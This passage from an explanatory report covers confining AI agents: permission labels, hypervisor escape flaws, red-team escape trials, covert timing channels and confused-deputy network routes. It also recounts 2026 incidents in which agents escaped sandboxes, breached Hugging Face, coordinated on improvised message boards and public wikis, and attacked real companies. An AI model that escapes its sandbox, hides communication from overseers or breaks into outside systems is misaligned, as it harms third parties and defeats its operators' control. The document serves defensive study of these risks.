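Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair, because a careful operator would not let the ordinary agent act without approval. They counted how many approvals each design needed on AgentDojo. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

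| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed about a third of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one.

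Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, she can read it once and the agent can then do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but the agent will also carry out any bad instruction she misses in the e-mail without another check.

On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner can do both without reading what strangers have written. Success on harder tasks depends more on what an agent does after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) reports that when either of two recovery features was removed from its system, still no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 35.0% in one case and 56.5% in the other.

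Ji and colleagues measured attacks and usefulness on different benchmarks, so their results do not show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent's rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, a test of everyday tool use, SEAgent with its memory component got 68.3% of tool calls right, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

### Shells, screens and the work of writing policies

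All these systems work best when a tool has a clear meaning. For example, a rule can check the recipient field of a mail tool. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, has one field that can contain almost anything, which is why the OpenAI employees' rule for "python" commands permitted so much.

Labels have a similar problem with a shell. A single command that runs the developer's tests may read hundreds of files, including code from strangers, so the system has to label all of the output untrusted. The agent then has to read that output to decide what to fix. A repair job consists largely of such decisions, so it is closer to the banking tasks that FIDES blocked than to posting a comment.

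Graphical desktops are harder still, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Shi and colleagues leave graphical interfaces out of Progent's scope, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt CaMeL to desktops. The planner writes a complete program, with branches for different situations, before any model looks at the screen, so it has to anticipate every situation that matters. A quarantined model then reads the screenshots, and a checker stops the work if it detects an attack. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues used the page's structure to separate a site's own buttons from its users' posts, but a plain screenshot has no such structure.

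Someone also has to prepare the labels and rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the planner needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, which the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted. The researchers consider adding these formats a modest, one-time job. Writing policies by hand is harder, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls it error-prone in its assessment of Progent. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, which people then corrected. One label still caused two false alarms, when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

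### Flow control around a compartment

If the developer's agent runs its shell commands in a compartment, nobody has to work out what each command means, because the command's direct effects stay inside. Anything that leaves can go through a few tools outside the compartment, such as one that sends a message to a given address or one that proposes a change to a given repository. Rules and labels can apply to these tools because what each tool does is clear.

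This works only if the tokens stay outside the guest too. An agent that holds the mail token can contact the mail server directly and bypass the policy. Progent has the same weakness when it runs as a separate proxy, because it cannot control tools built into the agent. The labels and the software that checks them should also stay outside the guest, because an agent with root access could otherwise rewrite them.

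A compartment can also satisfy the Rule of Two. Meta gives the example of a research assistant whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox with no logged-in accounts. The assistant can read any website and fill in forms because it has access to little private data.

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and only outside data is hostile. Kolluri and colleagues state that their approach does not cover hallucinations or misunderstood requests. If the developer asks the agent to delete unused files and it wrongly counts the customer's recordings among them, no untrusted text is involved, so the labels would not block the deletion. The hypervisor's limits do not depend on these assumptions, but they cannot distinguish a message to the customer from a message to a thief if both go through the same mail server.

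When using both controls, the developer should also give each customer's files a separate guest. Nobody can follow individual values through a shell, so the safe choice is to give everything that leaves a guest the combined label of everything that went in. If she puts two customers' files in one guest, only she may read what comes out, and the agent can't send even a harmless report to either customer without her approval. With separate guests, it can send each report to the customer whose files it used.

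## Whether the hypervisor boundary holds against a capable agent

Keeping each customer's files in a separate guest helps only if the guests stay separate. An escape occurs when software in a guest gains access to the host or another guest against the hypervisor's rules. If the developer's agent escaped, it could read her saved passwords and rewrite the labels and policies meant to restrict it.

Hypervisors have always had flaws that allow escapes. But exploiting one used to take skilled people and a lot of time, so a developer with ordinary secrets could reasonably assume that nobody would bother to attack them this way. That assumption became much weaker in 2026, when testers reported AI agents doing the same work in hours.

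### Recent flaws in Xen and KVM

A flaw in a hypervisor does not endanger every computer that runs it. Qubes OS publicly tracks which Xen security advisories affect it. Some don't, because the flaw only lets a guest crash or stall the computer, or is in a feature that Qubes does not use. The total number of Xen advisories therefore overstates the danger to Qubes users. But the tracker can cover only reported flaws, and new ones keep being reported, including those in the four Xen advisories of July 2026 that Qubes covered in a single bulletin.

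Configuration mattered just as much for Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a KVM flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2010. CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found the flaw and used it in kvmCTF, a Google programme that rewards successful attacks on KVM. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

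Januscape affects Intel and AMD hosts that allow nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that cloud customers are not affected if their provider does not allow nesting. The attacker also needs root access inside the guest. That requirement is an obstacle on a shared server where users have ordinary accounts, but several agent sandboxes deliberately give the agent root access.

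It is less clear how much an attacker could do with the flaw. The public demonstration only crashes the host. The Hacker News reports Kim's claim that a second, unreleased version takes full control of it. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* told the university's administrators that there were no known attacks in the wild.

Kernel developers released the fix on 4 July, two days before the public disclosure, but most people get their kernel from a Linux distribution, which has to prepare its own update. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of one distribution, Talos Linux, was still vulnerable. On 11 July, Arnold listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in his table. Updating the guest would not have helped, because the faulty code runs on the host. Until the updates arrived, administrators could protect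 their hosts by turning off nested virtualization. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* also recommends this and notes that nesting is off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.

CVE-2026-46316, nicknamed ITScape, is a flaw that affects only hosts with ARM processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Kernel developers had already fixed it when the entry appeared on 9 June, but distributions still had to release the fix and operators had to install it. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, from a company that makes software for managing virtual machines, says a customer with root access in a guest could run code as root on the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists a milder main effect, instability or a denial of service. The two companies' accounts would therefore give an operator different advice about how quickly to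 interrupt customers' work for an update.

VirtFusion names a third KVM escape from 2026, Zapscape, which affects Intel and AMD hosts. In March, Roy (2026) reported another KVM flaw in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, which two researchers found by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks). Like Januscape, this flaw exposed Intel and AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on. It also exposed those that use an older, software-based method of translating guests' memory addresses.

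### Agents that testers told to escape

Three groups have tested whether agents can escape a sandbox. All three told the agents to try, so their results indicate what agents can do but provide little evidence of how often an agent would try unprompted.

The University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed the earliest of these tests, SandboxEscapeBench. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes its 18 scenarios. In each, an agent with a shell in a container has to retrieve a protected file from the host. Leading models succeeded when the container was badly configured and had too much access to the host. They did not solve the scenarios that required attacking the kernel, and they found no new flaws. Models did better when they could generate more text, and some did better with a hint about the weakness. Some gave up early, and some reported success before completing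 the task.

SandboxEscapeBench tests containers, so it provides no direct evidence about hypervisors. The researchers ran every container inside a virtual machine to confine any agent that escaped.

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested the kind of virtual machine a developer might use. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how its author got early access to OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber and had it attack a QEMU/KVM guest on a Linux computer. The author told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and would win by breaking out of the guest and reading a particular file. The agent could do anything inside the guest.

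The first of the article's three reported escapes was only a host crash. After about an hour, the agent tried an attack it had written for Januscape, a vulnerability still unpatched on that computer, and the host froze. The author was sure the attack would have worked after more revision, but the public demonstration also freezes the host.

The other two attempts succeeded. After the author installed the latest updates for Debian 12, an older Linux distribution, the agent escaped using two flaws that developers had fixed but Debian had not. The author then built the newest version of QEMU with only the necessary features, and the agent escaped again using three flaws unknown at the time and one whose fix had not reached Debian.

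Some of the conditions favoured the agent. It ran on the host and connected to the guest from there, so it could keep working if the guest crashed. An agent confined to the guest would probably have found it harder to learn which software the host was running. The author had also turned off the processor's protections against certain hardware attacks, although the agent found these attacks too unreliable to use. When the host froze, the author restarted it and let the agent continue. A developer whose laptop kept freezing would know that something was wrong, even if she did not suspect the agent.

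The agent did less well against Firecracker. It froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. The author thought it might have escaped with more time.

OpenAI ran a much larger test, described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026. It set its strongest models against the systems that confine its agents during training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that teams of agents worked in parallel on isolated copies of those systems and generated or read hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. It told them to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate between compartments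 that were supposed to be separate.

The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines by combining several flaws. OpenAI says it has disclosed the flaws to the affected projects and fixed them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that this account comes from OpenAI itself, not from an independent audit. In a smaller review earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

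Diario TI also reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the testing continued. That could mean few were left, or only that these models had found the ones they were able to find. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today.

An agent repairing a software project has no instruction to escape, but a comment planted in the project could supply one. An agent may also look for a way around a restriction because it is stuck. In September, an OpenAI research model was asked to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a route to the internet that its operators had not meant to leave open. The model did not attack a hypervisor, and nobody has published how often agents on ordinary jobs do. But the incident shows that an agent can cross a boundary in pursuit of a harmless goal.

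### Less time to install a fix

When developers publish a fix, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. An attacker then needs time to work out how to exploit it, and operators have depended on that time to update their computers.

Suppose an operator installs a fix P days after its publication, and an attacker needs E days to turn the published change into a working attack. If E is smaller than P, the host is exposed for

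P − E days

and otherwise it is never exposed to that attacker. Ubuntu's fix for Januscape was still pending after seven days, so let P be 8. If a skilled person needs ten days to write the attack, the operator is safe. If an agent needs a few hours, she is exposed for nearly the whole eight days. She has not become any slower, and the flaw is no worse than before.

The numbers for E are only illustrative, since Trail of Bits' agent had not produced a clean attack on Januscape after its first hour. But in one real case, agents did exploit a flaw before it was patched. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents found a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine underneath their test environment, used it to gain root access, and eventually became administrators of part of the company's cloud systems. Axios describes it as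 a Linux flaw, so it may not have been in the hypervisor, but an operator would still have to patch either kind of flaw before an agent exploited it.

Agents also make it riskier to install only some fixes. Distributions that favour stability, such as Debian 12, keep old versions of programs and copy in only selected fixes, mostly those identified as security fixes. One of the flaws in Trail of Bits' first successful escape had no CVE number because its developers had fixed it as an ordinary bug. An agent can read through thousands of routine changes to find such a flaw, which would be tedious for a person.

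Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI and Trail of Bits both reported previously unknown flaws that their agents found, and a hypervisor's developers can also search their code before they release it. Attackers can't use a flaw once developers fix it and operators install the fix, so prompt updates become more important as defenders get better at finding flaws.

### Lampson's confinement problem

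Guests can also exchange information without escaping. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run another person's program on her data and be sure it would not pass the data on. Saltzer and Schroeder later illustrated this problem with the tax adviser.

A program that is prevented from writing files or sending messages can still leak information. Lampson pointed out that it could hide information in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel, which is a means of communication that was not designed as one. For example, a program can vary its demands on the computer, which changes how quickly other programs run, and those programs can detect the change.

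Suppose two guests take turns on the same processor. A program in the first guest sends a 1 by working the processor hard for a second and a 0 by doing nothing for a second. A program in the second guest repeatedly times a small job and records a 1 whenever the job is slow. Neither program reads the other's memory or does anything its guest isn't allowed to do, so the memory tables that stopped the agent from finding the developer's password can't block the signal.

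Lampson's remedy was to make the program's visible behaviour independent of the data. For example, the system could slow the program down so that it always appears to need the same amount of processor time. This wastes capacity, and the main reason for sharing a processor is to avoid waste.

In OpenAI's October test, agents in separate microVMs exchanged made-up secrets by changing and timing the contents of a shared processor cache. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate. In most of its tests of covert channels, the company pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a method for using it. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to use.

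Even a slow channel can be a serious risk if the secret is short. The table shows how long it takes to send different amounts of data at two illustrative speeds.

| What the agent sends | At 1 bit per second | At 10,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 4 minutes 16 seconds | Less than a tenth of a second |
| A 1-megabyte document | 93 days | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte of customer records | About 250 years | 9 days |

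A channel too slow for stealing a database may therefore still be fast enough to steal the key to it. Some channels are faster. Tom's Hardware cites a 2017 paper in which researchers connected two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud through a processor cache, quickly enough to carry a remote login session.

A covert channel requires cooperation at both ends, so a hijacked agent in one guest cannot use it to read another guest's data without help from inside that guest. Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown used similar timing effects to extract data without the victim's help. If the developer kept customers' records in a guest with no connections and browsed in another guest on the same computer, an attacker who took over the agents in both could use a covert channel to pass the records' encryption key from the first to the second and send it out from there. This setup would appear to satisfy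 Meta's Rule of Two, because neither guest has both private data and an outside connection, but the two guests together would have both.

The same channel would bypass the tags in qubes-mcp. Network monitoring would not detect the transfer, because no network traffic passes between the guests.

### Making escapes harder and less useful

An operator can remove devices and features that the agent does not need. Trail of Bits' agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it, because the guest had no display. Yet the author's stripped-down QEMU still contained an obscure feature that contributed to the final escape. A reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a QEMU maintainer, Paolo Bonzini, as saying that one of the flawed features was "only needed for Windows XP/2003" and should be retired. If the quotation is accurate, the developer of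 a modern Linux project had no use for the feature, but she would have needed to know it was there to remove it. A monitor such as Firecracker has an advantage here because it was small from the start.

Turning off nested virtualization would have protected Intel and AMD hosts from Januscape and, in most configurations, from the flaw that Roy reported. An agent that only needs containers would lose nothing, since these can run inside a guest without nesting. An agent that has to test an installer in a fresh virtual machine would be more limited, but the operator could create that machine next to the agent's guest instead of inside it, as qubes-mcp does.

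A second layer helps if the attacker needs a different flaw to get through it. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, disclosed such a case in February 2026. Diario TI reports that the flaw let a container's user run code as root in the surrounding guest, but as far as anyone knows the host and other containers remained safe.

Adding layers of isolation provides less protection when the layers depend on the same code. Firecracker's jailer, for example, relies on the host's kernel to enforce its restrictions, so an attacker who gains control of that kernel through a flaw in KVM can bypass them. The drawback of putting one virtual machine inside another is that the outer hypervisor has to allow nesting.

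Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a clean environment each time. The final escape came from a run of roughly 12 hours, so a guest that lasts only for a short job gives the agent less time to find a way out. That benefit shrinks if the agent's notes survive, because the agent can resume where it stopped. The agent in the trial kept a log of its findings at the author's request.

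Another approach is to put nothing valuable on the host. The developer could run her agents on a second computer with no saved passwords and only the customer records the job needs. An agent that escaped would then gain very little from the host, though it might still attack other computers on the same network. The Trail of Bits author accepted the risk of an escape during the trial because the test computer held nothing important.

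An organisation with many agents could use a separate host for each level of trust, so that agents reading strangers' web pages never share a processor with agents handling customer data. This would remove the shared cache and processor time that covert channels rely on, but the organisation would have to buy more computers and leave some of them partly idle. Shared storage could still connect the two groups, since OpenAI's agents signalled through the timing of disk writes.

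The most drastic proposal is Guillotine, a hypervisor design for AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, the researchers argue that a dangerous AI might study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it to find ways to undermine them later. They would therefore design the hypervisor together with the processor, memory, network card and storage, partly to close timing channels. If that failed, physical devices could disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre.

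A mechanical switch has no code for an agent to exploit, but a person or another system still has to decide when to use it. When OpenAI's model found an unintended route to the internet in September, the monitoring system detected it in under 15 minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, which would have been long enough to send out a stolen key. A switch can limit a long attack, but it cannot recover anything sent out before it is used.

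### Ordinary virtual machines and smaller ones

Schneier said of using a virtual machine to contain an AI agent, "It won't work." Trail of Bits makes the narrower claim that "an off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for a modern agent with strong hacking skills, and the trial supports this narrower claim well. The trial involved one computer with some careless settings, but the last escape succeeded against the newest QEMU with most unnecessary features removed, and it relied mainly on flaws that no operator could have patched.

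People who favour stripped-down hypervisors reply that most of those flaws should not have been within the agent's reach. The Stack, a technology news site, reports the argument that microVMs make the chain of attacks needed for escape substantially harder, though escape remains possible. Firecracker's result in the Trail of Bits trial and its much smaller size are both consistent with this argument.

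But replacing QEMU removes only part of the problem. Two of the four flaws in the final escape were in KVM, which Firecracker also uses, and the agent froze the Firecracker host through the Linux kernel. OpenAI's results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on microVMs. Its report refers to escapes from "hardened virtual machines", and Tom's Hardware says that the company is disclosing flaws in several microVM projects. OpenAI's agents had source code and an enormous budget, which few attackers could match today. Still, much of the source code for these hypervisors is public, and the budget required will probably fall.

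A single failed attempt on Firecracker is also weak evidence of how much longer an escape would take. A better test would run the same agent many times against each of several fully updated hypervisors, with the same budget each time, and report how often it escaped from each. Running the agent inside the guest, with no view of the host, would make the result more relevant to ordinary use.

For most of the developer's work, the hypervisor remains a strong barrier. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder, or follows a planted instruction to search for passwords, is still inside the guest. To escape, it needs a working attack on the hypervisor, and the published escapes came from specialised or unreleased models working on little else. If she lets such a model run anything for many hours, she should use a small, fully updated hypervisor on a computer she is willing to lose.

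## How permitted connections extend an agent's reach

Even a hypervisor with no flaws lets an agent use every connection the operator has permitted, and the agent may be able to use those connections to reach whatever the connected services can reach. Suppose a developer gives her agent's virtual machine no internet connection, only a link to her company's package server, which downloads software packages from the internet and stores copies for staff. If the agent can get the server to contact an address of the agent's choice, the agent has internet access through the server.

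### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this kind of failure its name. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records, and one customer chose the billing file for the debugging output.

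A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a less trusted caller. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a compiler with two sources of authority, its own and that of the customer using it. The customer had no permission to change the billing records, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite them.

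Hardy's solution was capabilities, which combine the name of an object with the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler the right to write to one particular file instead of just a file name. He couldn't have passed on a right to the billing file because he didn't have one. According to a summary from the Swiss technical university EPFL, capability systems protect against confused deputies, unlike systems based on access lists.

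This solution only partly fits a package server, which exists to download packages the agent can't download itself. If the server used only the agent's rights, it could not download anything, so the operator has to limit the server's own authority to the downloads the work requires.

### What the agent can reach before and after a compromise

The developer's agent also has a key for uploading its work to the company's code repository. Each arrow here points from a machine to one that it can connect to:

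```
agent's guest ──> package server ──> internet
      │                 └──────────> file store
      │
      └─────────> code repository ──> build server ──> test database
```

Let C be the set of machines where the agent can run its own commands, and let N(x) be the set of places machine x can connect to. The agent's reach is everything in C, plus everything in N(x) for each x in C, except the guest where it started.

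| Machines the agent controls | What it can reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The guest | Package server, code repository | 2 |
| The guest and the package server | Those two, the internet and the file store | 4 |
| The guest and the build server | Package server, code repository, build server, test database | 4 |
| All three | Everything in the graph | 6 |

Compromising the package server doubles the number of places the agent can reach, and this understates the change because the count treats the whole internet as one place. If the agent instead tricks the server into misusing its own access, making it a "confused deputy", the agent may gain only part of this reach. For example, the server might send web requests for the agent without letting it run commands or open the file store.

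The agent may be able to control the build server without attacking anything. Many companies automatically test each proposed change by running it, so the agent's code can run on the build server before a colleague reviews it. Restricting the agent's upload key to proposing changes protects the repository's existing contents but doesn't keep the agent's code inside the compartment.

An operator who checks only the guest's own connections will miss what the agent can reach through them. The single outgoing router in qubes-mcp leaves fewer connections to check, but the operator still has to know what lies beyond it.

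### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in a separate container with no direct internet access. The containers got software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this server had internet access so it could download them.

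Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server, a service they were permitted to use, to make it send requests to the internet for them as a confused deputy. Other agents had already done this during training in May. On 9 July, one agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, so the agent went through the package server instead.

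The agents were trying to complete their tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They found 14 users' credentials publicly exposed on the internet. By combining these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they eventually ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

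The agents also used automated testing to run their code. On 13 July, they opened a draft change in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, and the repository's test system ran the code even though Hugging Face never released the change.

The package server also connected the agents to one another, because they could leave notes on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the server as an improvised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. In a graph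 of the compartments, a server that every agent can write to and read from works like an arrow between each pair of agents.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of prohibited internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
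| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrative control of the package server, and began to rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |

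The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and nearly eight weeks after their first access on 26 May. The agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, not their traffic to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had already found and stopped the intrusion on their side, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure.

People had seen parts of the problem three times before the breach, though better alerts would probably have helped. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the flaw they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents found another flaw the next day.

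### Name lookups, public wikis and open test machines

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. On 20 September, a model still reached the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names of websites and other machines into numerical addresses. Name lookups can involve servers outside the compartment, so an operator has to restrict them like any other traffic. Operators can easily overlook DNS because it seems like a supporting function rather than a connection.

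OpenAI blamed a DNS misconfiguration, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. Detection was much faster than in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, while the training run was still underway.

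In a separate case, OpenAI had given agents controlled web access for research tasks. The agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI had blocked them from posting, but they still edited wiki pages. No automated system noticed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*. A moderator found the messages first, and four outside researchers later looked for more.

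The machines running Anthropic's agents were connected to the internet, so the agents did not have to get around any barrier to reach it. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company. Both companies mistakenly believed that the machines had no internet connection, and the instructions told the models so.

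The models had orders to break into fictional targets, and they attacked real ones instead:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
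- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July, but the earliest dates from April, so at least one went unnoticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which agents with an open connection misuse it, because Anthropic did not report how many runs had one.

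These failures had different causes, and a fix for one would not necessarily have prevented the others:

| Cause | Case | What the operator had assumed | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed service | OpenAI's package server | The server would contact outside sites only to download packages | A separate limit on the server's connections |
| Overlooked protocol | DNS on 20 September | Name lookups gave no access to the internet | Blocking lookups that go outside |
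| Overlooked protocol | Public wikis | Agents that could not post could not change a page | Stored copies of web pages |
| Wrong configuration | Anthropic's test machines | The machines were offline | Trying to connect from inside before the test |

The DNS case could also be classed as a misconfiguration, since OpenAI describes it that way. None of these routes to the internet depended on a hypervisor flaw. The escape tests described earlier measure a different risk, so an operator could pass all of them and still leave a machine connected to the internet by mistake.

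An agent may try to use the internet access it has been given in ways its operators did not intend. OpenAI reports that in a test by AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use an outgoing connection to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, but AISI considered it outside what it had allowed.

### Stored copies and one-way transfer

The most direct remedy is to cut the package server's connection to the internet. Before starting the agent, the developer could download the packages her project uses and put them on a server with no internet connection. An agent that took over this server would gain access to the file store but not the internet.

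OpenAI's "offline world" is a large indexed collection of stored web pages where models can practise searching, browsing and using applications without touching live sites. According to Engadget, the company says that training and most testing do not need the live internet. OpenAI had already limited high-risk work to stored pages, according to its August technical report, but allowed case-by-case requests for live pages in other research.

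Stored pages alone did not confine the model that got out on 20 September. It was in the offline world at the time and left through the DNS misconfiguration. OpenAI had also kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that its red-team agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since fixed flaws and tightened the network restrictions, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

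Stored copies can also hinder the work, since a package may be missing or out of date and a model's training may depend on many different resources. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who wrote in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which makes them harder to protect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had objected to the stricter idea of disconnecting whole data centres. He argued that research teams would practically have to move into them, and doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company acting alone. OpenAI's design avoids that problem by cutting off the models while keeping some connections for its staff and systems, but its red team found flaws in those connections.

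How the copies are updated affects what the agent can send out. If the package server downloads a missing package whenever the agent asks for it, the agent can cause a message to leave the network and choose part of its contents. One-way transfer avoids this. A separate machine outside the compartment downloads packages from a list written by the operator and copies them in. It accepts nothing in return, so the agent cannot influence what it requests. Special hardware can enforce this with a link that physically carries data only one way.

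The agent could still receive a malicious package, since one-way transfer limits only what gets out. To get the repaired project back, the developer can copy it out once, after shutting down the guest, so the agent never has an outgoing connection it can use repeatedly.

### Narrower services and separate credentials

If the package server has to stay online, the operator can use a firewall to limit its outbound connections to the package libraries it needs. The firewall should be on another machine that the agent can't control. OpenAI's plan after the incident included network gateways, independent firewalls, and controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

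Even permitted sites that seem safe need scrutiny. A server that downloads Python packages might be allowed to connect to PyPI, but anyone with an account can also publish packages there, as Mythos 5 did. An agent that could send arbitrary requests to PyPI might therefore reach every computer that installs its package. The wiki case shows why a rule that only blocks posting may not be enough. A firewall in front of OpenAI's package server would probably have kept the agents away from most of the sites they used in July, but nobody has tested this.

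Each compartment should also have its own credential for each service. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package server, and they used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. With separate credentials, the server can give each compartment a private area or refuse to store anything from it. The operator can also see which compartment made each request.

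The July incident is only weak evidence that separate credentials help. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July, but agents had a new message board by 8 July because the rebuilt server accepted some changes from callers with no credential. Separate credentials help only if the service checks them on every request, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

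A shared service can also preserve what earlier agents left behind. Axios reports that on 19 July, a different OpenAI model found signing-key material from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, so it did not have to repeat the earlier attack. Giving each compartment its own copy of the package server, and deleting the copy when the job ends, would prevent later agents from finding such material there. The copies would use more memory and storage, but a store of ready-made packages is easy to copy.

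### Requiring more than one failure

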